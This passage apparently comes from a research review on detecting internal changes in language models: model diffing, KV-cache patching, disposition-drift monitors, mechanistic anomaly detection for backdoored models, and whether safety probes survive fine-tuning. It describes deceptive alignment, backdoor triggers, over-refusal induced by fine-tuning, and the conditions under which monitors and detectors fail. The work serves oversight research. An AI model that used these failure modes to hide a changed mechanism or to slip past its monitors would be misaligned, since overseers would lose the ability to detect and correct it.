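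A low score is also harder to interpret in deeper networks, because it could mean either a new function or a new order of steps. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, since symmetrising the whole network would take too much computation. Suppose one network multiplies x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, and another multiplies x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. The results are always equal, but the layer-by-layer formulas give a similarity of zero.

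### Comparing features

*Model diffing* is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. One of its main tools is the *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works like a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for two models at once. On input x, feature j has the same strength fⱼ(x) in both models, but it has a separate direction dⱼ in each:

base model's activation ≈ sum of fⱼ(x) × dⱼ(base)

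chat model's activation ≈ sum of fⱼ(x) × dⱼ(chat)

A feature seems to be new in the chat model if its direction has zero length in the base model. Researchers measure this with a score that is 0.5 when the direction has equal length in both models and 1 when it has zero length in the base model. If the length is 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the score is 0.95, and they would call the feature "chat-only".

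Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features are not new at all. The original crosscoder keeps its descriptions short by adding a penalty for each active feature, equal to its strength times the total length of its two directions. This can make an old feature look new in two ways:

- *Complete shrinkage* occurs when a feature is present in the base model but weaker there. Shortening its base direction to zero can save more in penalties than it costs in accuracy.
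- *Latent decoupling* occurs when the crosscoder describes the same concept with different features in the two models. One shared feature with two directions costs as much as two separate features with one direction each, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

*Latent scaling* is a way to check whether a feature that seems new in the chat model is also present in the base model. It takes the feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model's activations. The base multiple divided by the chat multiple is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

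In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the check. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a fixed budget, keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text. Nearly all of its chat-only features passed. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request the model refuses.

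The researchers also tested whether these features affect the output. They added features to the base model's activations, let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. They ranked 3,176 features from the new crosscoder by how specific to the chat model they seemed. Over the first nine words or word pieces tested, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which features would close the gap.

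Even the better crosscoder captures only part of the difference between the models. Using all its features closed 59% of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations it missed carried at least as much of the difference. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or made an old one respond to different inputs. Counting chat-only features therefore can't settle the dispute over whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms.

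### Moving internal states between versions

Researchers can test whether a difference between two versions affects behaviour by transferring internal states from one to the other. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) did this with the *KV cache*, the store of information that a transformer keeps about the tokens it has already processed. For each token, every attention layer stores a key, which helps determine how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information passed on to them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these keys and values.

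If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in German, the change could occur while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. Loos and Eberle separated the two by letting one version read the prompt and the other write the answer from the first version's cache. They did this in both directions:

- If the base model answers in German from the fine-tuned model's cache, that cache is enough to produce the behaviour.
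- If the fine-tuned model stops answering in German when it uses the base model's cache, it relies on its own cache.

In one study, researchers trained LoRA versions of three models, with four to eight billion weights each, on 12 tasks. Habits of style, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly carried over to the unmodified base model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, as did many broader tendencies. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave badly misaligned answers to 7.2% of unrelated questions. The base model did so for 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, and for none when it used its own.

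Skills behaved differently. The base model couldn't extract data into a strict format when it answered from the fine-tuned model's cache, but the fine-tuned model could still do it from the base model's cache. The first result alone might only mean that the base model couldn't read an unfamiliar encoding, but the second shows that the skill depends on computation during the answer.

The effect was concentrated at a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could easily link a learned behavior to them. Similarly, Minder and colleagues had found that 40% of their chat-only features were active mainly on such markers.

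Loos and Eberle also found that the training settings can change where the same behaviour arises. They let one version of Qwen2.5 read all but the last token of the prompt and the other version continue from there. The figures show how often the answers were in German:

| Training | Base model, fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model, base cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00001 | 78–97% | about 0% |
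| LoRA, learning rate 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| All weights, learning rate 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The range of 78–97% covers all the LoRA learning rates. The model in the last row produces German mainly while it writes, whereas the model in the first row depends on how it read the prompt. The two are hard to tell apart from their answers alone. This is good evidence that two fine-tuned models can share a behaviour but produce it at different stages, though it doesn't show what steps either model takes within those stages.

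Patching can also disrupt a model. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache throughout a task that involved turning sentences into structured commands, 17% to 41% of their answers ended in meaningless repetition. Failures like these provide little evidence about where a skill normally arises.

### Following a trait during fine-tuning

Developers may care more about whether a model is becoming more harmful or more inclined to flatter than about every internal change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews monitors that follow such traits during fine-tuning. These monitors find a direction in the activations that separates answers showing a trait from answers that don't, then track how far the model moves along it. If answers without the trait average 1 on this direction and answers with it average 5, a model that moves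 from 1 to 2 has covered a quarter of the distance between them.

*Persona vectors*, from 2025, is an early example of an internal monitor. In 2026, Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor using four kinds of training data and tested it on three new ones. By Kaplan's account, it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, but it detected the change at about the same point in training as tests of the model's answers did, so it gave little or no early warning. Kaplan also notes that none of the papers on these monitors reports a null test, which would show how far the reading moves when the model hasn't changed.

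Kaplan's experiment shows that such a monitor can detect a change before it appears in a model's answers. He fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal reading and the model's behaviour shifted together as that share grew. In Qwen3.5-9B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the internal reading also moved steadily, but until three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice.

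With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen model's answers also grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. The internal reading had therefore detected a real change that the usual behavioural test missed. It is less clear how reasoning hid the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

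Like any probe, a trait reading can still move because of representational drift alone, or miss a new route to the same behaviour.

### What each method requires

In the table, drift again means a new encoding with the same computation.

| Method | Access needed | Dependence on data | Can it tell drift from a new computation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | Activations of both versions | High | No. It ignores rotations, but other recodings lower the score |
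| Cosine similarity of raw weights | Weights of both versions | None | No. Reordering the neurons lowers the score |
| Tensor similarity | Weights of networks with polynomial parts | None, but it assumes bell-curve inputs | Partly. It ignores recodings, but it can also miss a new algorithm for the same function |
| Crosscoder | Activations of both versions, and enough text to train it | High | Partly. It can match a feature whose direction has moved, but doesn't show how either model computes it |
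| KV-cache patching | Ability to run both versions and exchange their caches | Moderate, since someone must choose the prompts and the behaviour | Partly. A successful transfer shows where a behaviour arises, but a failed one may be due to drift |
| Trait directions | Activations, and examples with and without the trait | High | No. Either could move the reading |

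## How can an unusual route be spotted on a single input?

The methods in the last section compare two versions of a model, but a developer may also want to know whether one fixed model reached a particular answer in its usual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to flag outputs that a model produces for different reasons than its outputs on a *trusted set*, a collection of examples where people know or assume the model works normally. The detector doesn't have to identify the unusual reason, and developers don't have to supply examples of the behaviour they fear, as they would to train an ordinary activation monitor.

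### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022, when he led the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a vault with a diamond inside, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has worked out internally when people can't rely on its outputs.)

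In every trusted example, the model predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the predicted pictures look the same, so checking them doesn't reveal the swap. But the usual explanation, that the cameras keep receiving light from the same undisturbed object, no longer holds. A detector for this change in explanation could flag the prediction for someone to investigate.

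Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag an input that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the input looks normal, and ignore an unusual input that the model handles in the usual way. Ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that are themselves unusual.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a much smaller example. A program takes three positive whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). This can happen in two ways:

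- *b is at least as large as a and c.* For 3, 9 and 5, both maxima are 9.
- *a and c are equal, and both are larger than b.* For 7, 2 and 7, both maxima are 7.

If we draw the numbers at random from 1 to 100, then in 33.8% of draws the two maxima are equal because both are b, and in only 0.5% they are equal because two separate inputs happen to match. The program gives the same output and runs the same instructions in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by recording which input supplied each maximum.

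### Turning "the usual reason" into something a computer can check

ARC plans to find an explanation of how the model's weights produce its behaviour on the trusted set, then check whether that explanation still accounts for the model's output on each new input.

ARC doesn't expect to explain much about a complex model by mathematical proof, so it has tried to formalise weaker arguments that make a conclusion plausible without guaranteeing it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ARC looks for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a computation and some arguments about it and estimates how the computation behaves. The estimator treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection.

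For example, Neyman considers how often k and k + 2 are both prime when k lies between e¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰¹. About 1% of numbers in that range are prime, so the first estimate is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But if k is prime then it is odd, so k + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 0.02%. Testing random numbers could also produce an estimate, but it wouldn't explain the result.

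ARC also suggests a rule for using such explanations. Suppose a behaviour has several separate reasons, and developers are confident that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. They don't know which reasons are bad, so any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good ones. The rule flags a new input if at least one of these sets fails to account for it.

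In Neyman's program, the first reason accounts for 98.6% of the cases in which the output is 1, and the second for 1.4%. If ε is 2%, the first reason might be the only good one, so the rule flags 7, 2 and 7 but not 3, 9 and 5. If ε is 1%, neither reason covers enough cases alone, so both must be good and the rule flags nothing. The rule can therefore still work when the trusted set contains a few bad cases, but it will also flag harmless reasons if they are rare enough.

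ARC acknowledges that it may be impossible to find explanations of this kind for large models. Even defining a good estimator is difficult. Neyman's thesis includes a proof that no efficient estimator can have three properties that all seem reasonable, one of which is keeping its probability estimates between 0 and 1. (The proof assumes that P and PP, two classes of computational problem, are different.) None of the detectors in the experiments below uses a formal explanation.

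### Are different mechanisms always distinguishable?

Some pairs of mechanisms might also be impossible for any fast method to distinguish, even with full access to the computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility with the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers. To test n, you choose a random number a below n, divide aⁿ by n, and see whether the remainder is a. Primes always pass. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail within a few tries. For instance, 9 fails with a = 2 because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9.

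A few numbers that aren't prime pass for every a. The smallest of these *Carmichael numbers* is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A number can therefore pass because it is prime or by coincidence, and the result doesn't show which.

Mathematicians used the Fermat test long before they found better tests that can tell these cases apart. Similarly, a model might learn to predict what cameras will show without containing an efficient way to tell a real diamond from a fake.

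Christiano knew of no clear example of two mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart. He still put the chance of a general guarantee strong enough to rule out camera tampering at only about 20%. Such a guarantee would have to cover every possible computation, and the lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for so strong a claim. If the guarantee fails, interpretability can't solve the problem either, because understanding a model doesn't help if no efficient check exists. Developers would need other protection, such as sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier.

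Christiano's doubt is about the worst case, but a detector could be useful without working on every conceivable mechanism. ARC therefore also encouraged experiments with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. The network in the last section that learned to answer 9 for images with a small black diamond had a backdoor. In these experiments, researchers know which mechanism produces each answer, so they can measure whether a detector flags the right ones.

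### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a similar test in which the trigger is a name. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The training examples had correct answers when the prompt contained "Alice" and answers that followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it is in the *eastern* hemisphere. Bob is wrong about New York but right about Tokyo, so a model could reach the correct answer for Tokyo by two different routes.

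The researchers fitted their detector only to Alice's easy questions. It then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They trained a probe at each layer of the model, so every question produced a list of readings, x. From the trusted questions they calculated the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the readings vary and how they vary together. The detector's score was the *Mahalanobis distance*:

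d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a list of readings is from the average, compared with the normal variation in each direction. Suppose two unrelated readings both average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The readings (3, 0) get a score of 3, whereas (0, 5) get only 1, because the second reading often moves that far.

The best versions of the detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The detector did worst on topics where the models had barely learned to treat the two names differently.

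### When the name no longer gives the answer away

This test was too easy. EleutherAI, the non-profit where two of the researchers worked, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name. It replaced Alice and Bob with two groups of names and kept the names in the trusted set out of the final test.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of detectors on the harder test. Some used the model's activations directly, while others estimated how much the answer would change if they ablated each attention head. They found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four topics on which both models had learned Bob's rule:

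| Topic | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic in both models, but in Llama they did no better than chance, or barely better, on the other two topics. The population scores call for some caution, because under Alice's names the right answer was yes on the easy questions and no on all the hard ones.

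Using several detectors together may not help much, because they tended to fail on the same topics. Scores from different activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with one another. Ablation-based detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions on which Alice and Bob agree, like the one about Tokyo, from those on which they disagree. The first group is the closest the experiment comes to a strict mechanism shift, since the answer is the same and only the route should differ. On Mistral's activations, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they didn't. The detector therefore doesn't depend on the answer being wrong. It may still respond to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to the rule the model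 follows, because each kind of name always appears with the same rule.

Detectors can do better when they process many new inputs at once. The best such method looked for directions in which the new activations varied more than the trusted ones, and its AUROC averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The best detectors that scored one input at a time averaged 0.85 and 0.76. Processing inputs in batches can reveal a recurring fault, but it may happen too late to stop the first serious case.

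### Why the detectors failed on Llama

EleutherAI found that the distance between the two contexts in activation space explained most of the pattern. For a given layer, it calculated

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations in the two contexts, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. If the averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.04. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1.

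The two contexts were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Llama also followed Bob's rules less confidently, which might partly explain the detection failures. But detection also failed on some topics where Llama clearly did follow Bob's rules, so a model can develop a second way of answering that these detectors miss. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and made this work a lower priority.

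Developers can't use the formula to predict that their detector will fail, because calculating it requires examples from Bob's context, and developers looking for an unknown anomaly have examples only from Alice's.

### Finding which examples depend on the same weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) builds on *influence functions*, a statistical tool for estimating how one example affects a model's behaviour on another, and doesn't use activations. If a classifier recognises two aeroplanes with the same wing detector, damaging that detector should raise the loss on both. The damage should have less effect on an image that the model labels an aeroplane because of a hidden trigger.

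The method has four steps:

1. Start from the finished model and make a long series of small random changes to its weights, while keeping the weights near their original values and the loss on normal examples low.
2. After each change, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted example. Since nobody has labelled the new input, count the model's original answer as correct.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
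4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

If z₁, …, zₙ are the trusted examples and L(x) is the list of losses on input x, the score is

score(x) = (1/n) × [corr(L(x), L(z₁)) + … + corr(L(x), L(zₙ))].

Here is how it might work with one trusted image, two new ones and four sets of altered weights:

| | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Image with a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
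| Loss after change 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss after change 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss after change 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Loss after change 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the trusted aeroplane | – | 0.8 | 0 |

All three images have the same average loss, but the correlations distinguish them. The loss on the new aeroplane mostly rises and falls with the loss on the trusted one, while the loss on the image with the trigger doesn't.

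A simple average can be misleading for image classifiers, because a normal picture of a frog may have little in common with trusted pictures of lorries. Keenan and colleagues therefore also tried averaging within each class and keeping the highest average.

### How well functional attribution works

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven others on 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor. They used a rating that rewards stopping the backdoor and penalises any loss of normal accuracy:

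rating = (fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing has a rating of 0.5. One that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10%, but lowers normal accuracy from 90% to 85%, is rated 0.925. The best version of functional attribution that judged one image at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. The researchers chose the flagging threshold that gave the highest rating, which a developer couldn't do without knowing which images had triggers. The advantage was also smaller when the backdoor was rare in the training data. When it appeared in only 0.1% of the training images, functional attribution was rated 0.63 and the best rival 0.59.

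In the language-model tests, Gemma 2 2B was trained to reply with a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained a particular tag or, in another version, described the user as a software engineer, and to answer normally otherwise. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test, including tests of the tag on Llama 3.1 8B. On the software-engineer backdoor, four detectors that used activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Functional attribution also kept working when training had disguised the backdoor's activations, because it doesn't rely on them.

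However, a simple text filter could catch the fixed hostile sentence that these language models produce. A test on one of the quirky models is more relevant, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False" to addition problems. Functional attribution separated them perfectly when it examined all the test questions together. But this test used the two original names, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Activation-based detectors can also get perfect scores on addition, and the result doesn't show how functional attribution would do on the topics where those detectors failed in Llama.

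Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the suspicious inputs.

### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the method should work. Changing a network's weights in some directions, which they call *sharp*, quickly raises its loss on normal examples. In *flat* directions, the weights can move a long way with little effect on normal performance. A mechanism that relied on sharp directions would damage normal performance, so ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A mechanism that stays hidden should therefore depend mostly on flat directions.

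For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs x and z is approximately

g(x)ᵀ C g(z),

where g(x) lists how strongly the loss on x responds to each weight, and C describes how the random changes vary. Suppose there are only two weights, which change independently. If the loss on a trusted example responds only to the first, and the loss on a triggered one only to the second, then g(z) = (1, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). The covariance is zero, so the method flags the triggered example.

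Normal and triggered inputs are harder to separate in real networks. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues ranked the directions from sharpest to flattest and counted how many they needed to capture 90% of the response to weight changes. The count was 208 for normal images and 1,605 for images with a trigger. The two groups still overlapped, and a combined measure that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. Keenan and colleagues note that larger models may differ, and that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

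### A new route may be harmless

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted example, and the model then proposes a clever defence that stops a real robber. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so a detector might flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Similarly, if a network answered the trusted examples from memory and new ones by a general rule, a detector could flag the general rule even though it is the better route.

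False alarms matter because real anomalies may be very rare. One threshold that Keenan and colleagues suggest would flag 5% of trusted examples. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous and the detector also flags 5% of normal inputs, people will have to investigate about 500 false alarms for each real anomaly.

One reply is to add a second sensor, such as the pressure plate ARC imagines under the diamond. In the trusted examples, the camera and the plate agree because both readings depend on the diamond being there. After a successful defence, they still agree for that reason. A robber who tampers with both sensors can also make them agree, but their agreement then no longer depends on the diamond. A detector based on why the sensors agree, and not just on what each one shows, might therefore flag tampering but accept the defence. ARC has only sketched how this would work. For some purposes,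 developers could also accept the false alarms and have people review every unfamiliar case.

Tests on the quirky models show that even a simple, harmless change can make detection fail. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.52, close to chance. Johnston and colleagues think the extreme change in the answers may have contributed.

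### The trusted set may already be compromised

The outputs in a trusted set are much easier to check than the reasons behind them. A model with a harmful goal might behave well during training because good behaviour leads to its deployment (*deceptive alignment*). Its answers on the trusted set would then already serve that goal. If it later turned against its developers, it would do so for the same underlying reason, so a detector might find nothing unusual.

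ARC replies that the two cases could still differ in their details. On the trusted set, the answers vary with the model's beliefs about each question, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it betrays its developers, that decision changes. A detector could in principle register this change even though the goal is the same, but it would have to do so without also flagging every new topic. This is the same problem of choosing a level of detail that arose with the Clock and the Pizza, and nobody has shown how to solve it for a goal like this one.

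Keenan and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by adding images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 with simple averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.88 with averaging by class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The method can therefore still work with a few bad examples, but a deceptive model could have the same goal on *every* trusted example. Removing examples with bad outputs wouldn't help, because the model's outputs on the trusted set would all be good. Keenan and colleagues accept that the method requires examples on which people can trust the mechanism as well as the output.

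### Implanted triggers may not resemble natural shifts

Backdoors may be unusually easy to detect because their designers want them to leave normal behaviour alone, which the argument from flat directions relies on. Natural routes, however, can share many parts. In the small transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, copying from the prompt and the hybrid strategy used almost the same second layer. Damage to that layer would probably raise the loss under both strategies, so the losses could be strongly correlated even though the routes differ.

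Backdoors are still useful test cases because researchers know the right answer, and a detector that misses them is unlikely to catch anything subtler. Keenan and colleagues also tested some anomalies that nobody had implanted. For images with small alterations designed to fool a classifier, the method's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the type of alteration. On photographs from unfamiliar datasets, the method was competitive but usually not the best. In both cases the inputs themselves were unusual, so the results don't show that the method can detect a new route on an ordinary input.

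ARC suggested more natural tests in 2022. In one, a model must output "yes" if at least one of two statements is true. It may do so because it classifies the first statement as true or because it classifies the second as true. If the trusted set contains only cases of the first kind, a detector should flag cases of the second kind, even though the answer is the same and there is no trigger to find. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Keenan and colleagues ran a test like this.

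## What happens to a monitor when the model beneath it changes?

An activation monitor, unlike an anomaly detector, checks for one chosen property, such as harmfulness. Developers often train its probe on one version of a model and keep using it after they update the model. Whether the probe still works depends on how the update affected the activations it reads.

### What a linear probe assumes

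For an input with activations x, a linear probe calculates the score

s = w · x + b

and flags the input if s is above a threshold. The weights w pick out a direction in the activations, and b is a constant. The probe works only if the model still encodes the property in these activations, encodes it along w, and gives harmful and harmless inputs scores on opposite sides of the threshold.

Each of these assumptions can fail on its own. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, and harmful and harmless prompts each form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The probe reads the first coordinate and flags anything above 2. The table shows three possible updates. A fresh probe is one that developers train on the updated model's activations.

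| Update | Centre of harmless prompts | Centre of harmful prompts | Old probe's AUC | Harmful prompts flagged | Fresh probe's AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Both clouds shift | (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.998 | 16% | 0.998 |
| The direction turns | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.5 | 2% | 0.998 |
| The property disappears | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 2% | 0.5 |

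After the shift, the old probe ranks the prompts as well as before, but it misses 84% of the harmful ones because its threshold is now too high. A shift the opposite way would cause false alarms instead. When the direction turns by 90°, the old probe is no better than chance, although the second coordinate now separates the prompts well. The old probe gives the same results when the property disappears, so developers can't tell from its failure alone whether there is anything left to recover.

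A smaller rotation does less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that for round clouds like these, a rotation of θ multiplies the old probe's separation by cos θ. A 30° rotation would reduce the distance from 4 to 3.46 and the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993.

### Which updates make a monitor stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of old probes on updated models. Duan trained probes on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, and whether it is really unsafe or only sounds unsafe. Duan calls the probe for the last property the refusal monitor.

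The models then went through twelve kinds of update while the probes stayed the same. Five were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA fine-tuning, on general instructions, safety or privacy. Another three merged those LoRA additions into the original weights. The last, *QLoRA*, trained a safety LoRA on top of a quantised model.

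Duan tested each combination at six layers, with five probes trained on different subsets of the data. Three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 test cells in total. A large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
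| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

There is less evidence here than the number of cells suggests. Merging a LoRA hardly changes what the model computes, and almost exactly the same cells failed before and after merging. The five probes in each setting also shared most of their training data. The fine-tuning results therefore come from four trained adapters in each of two models. The contrast with quantisation appeared in both models and is too large to be chance, but other fine-tuning data could give quite different percentages.

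Duan's explanation is that quantisation tries to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no reason to keep the activations where they were. The damage also depended heavily on the property:

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Large drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57.1% |
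| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 7.9% |

A third of the cells behind these figures are quantisation cells, so the figures understate the effect of fine-tuning. At most 16 of the personal-information monitor's 360 large drops can have come from quantisation, so at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells had a large drop.

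Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that this monitor read. But the refusal monitor stayed fairly stable after safety training, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it.

### What a small fall in AUC can hide

The harmfulness monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.024, but its median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.10. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, so it would miss about 100 more of every 1,000 harmful prompts than before. AUC takes every threshold into account, while a deployed monitor uses a single strict one, where a small overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts matters much more.

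The figure of 100 is rough, because the two medians may come from different cells and the test set had only about 150 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm, so one or two unusual prompts can determine the threshold.

Duan doesn't say how the threshold was set after an update. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate normally involves choosing a new threshold from the updated model's scores on harmless prompts. If Duan did this, the loss of 0.10 remains even after recalibration and doesn't include the effect of keeping the old threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the shift doesn't change recall at 1% false positives, but the deployed monitor, which keeps its old threshold, misses 84% of harmful prompts.

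Tsatsos's results show that this can happen in practice. With their default threshold, probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful in the base models, and on 38% to 68% when the same probes and threshold were used on versions of those models with further training. The AUC on that set of prompts changed by at most 0.042.

### Predicting and repairing the failures

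Retesting every monitor after every update takes work, so Duan tried to predict which ones would fail. The predictors used information available before the test, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two groups of activations. When a family of updates was not in its training data, a predictor's ranking of the losses correlated at 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. When a model was not in the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gap than the margin Duan had set in advance. The predictor can help developers decide which monitors to check first, but for a new model it is little better than simple averages.

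Duan's repair needs no labels. Developers run the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fit a map A that turns each new activation x back into the old one. The old probe then takes Ax as its input. In the two-dimensional example, A would turn (0, 4) back into (4, 0). The same map works for every monitor at that layer.

Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 would meet the second condition without any repair. But recovery was typically much better than that. The personal-information monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made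 the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two versions.

Duan also reports that no cell needed its scores recalibrated. Recalibration normally only rescales the scores, which can't change the AUC, so this result is weak evidence about thresholds. Developers still need to check the threshold after realignment.

### Why some probes survive heavier training

Tsatsos found that much heavier training did much less damage. He trained probes on four base models, using safe and unsafe prompts that shared alarming words, such as "kill" in prompts about killing a Python process and killing a person. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

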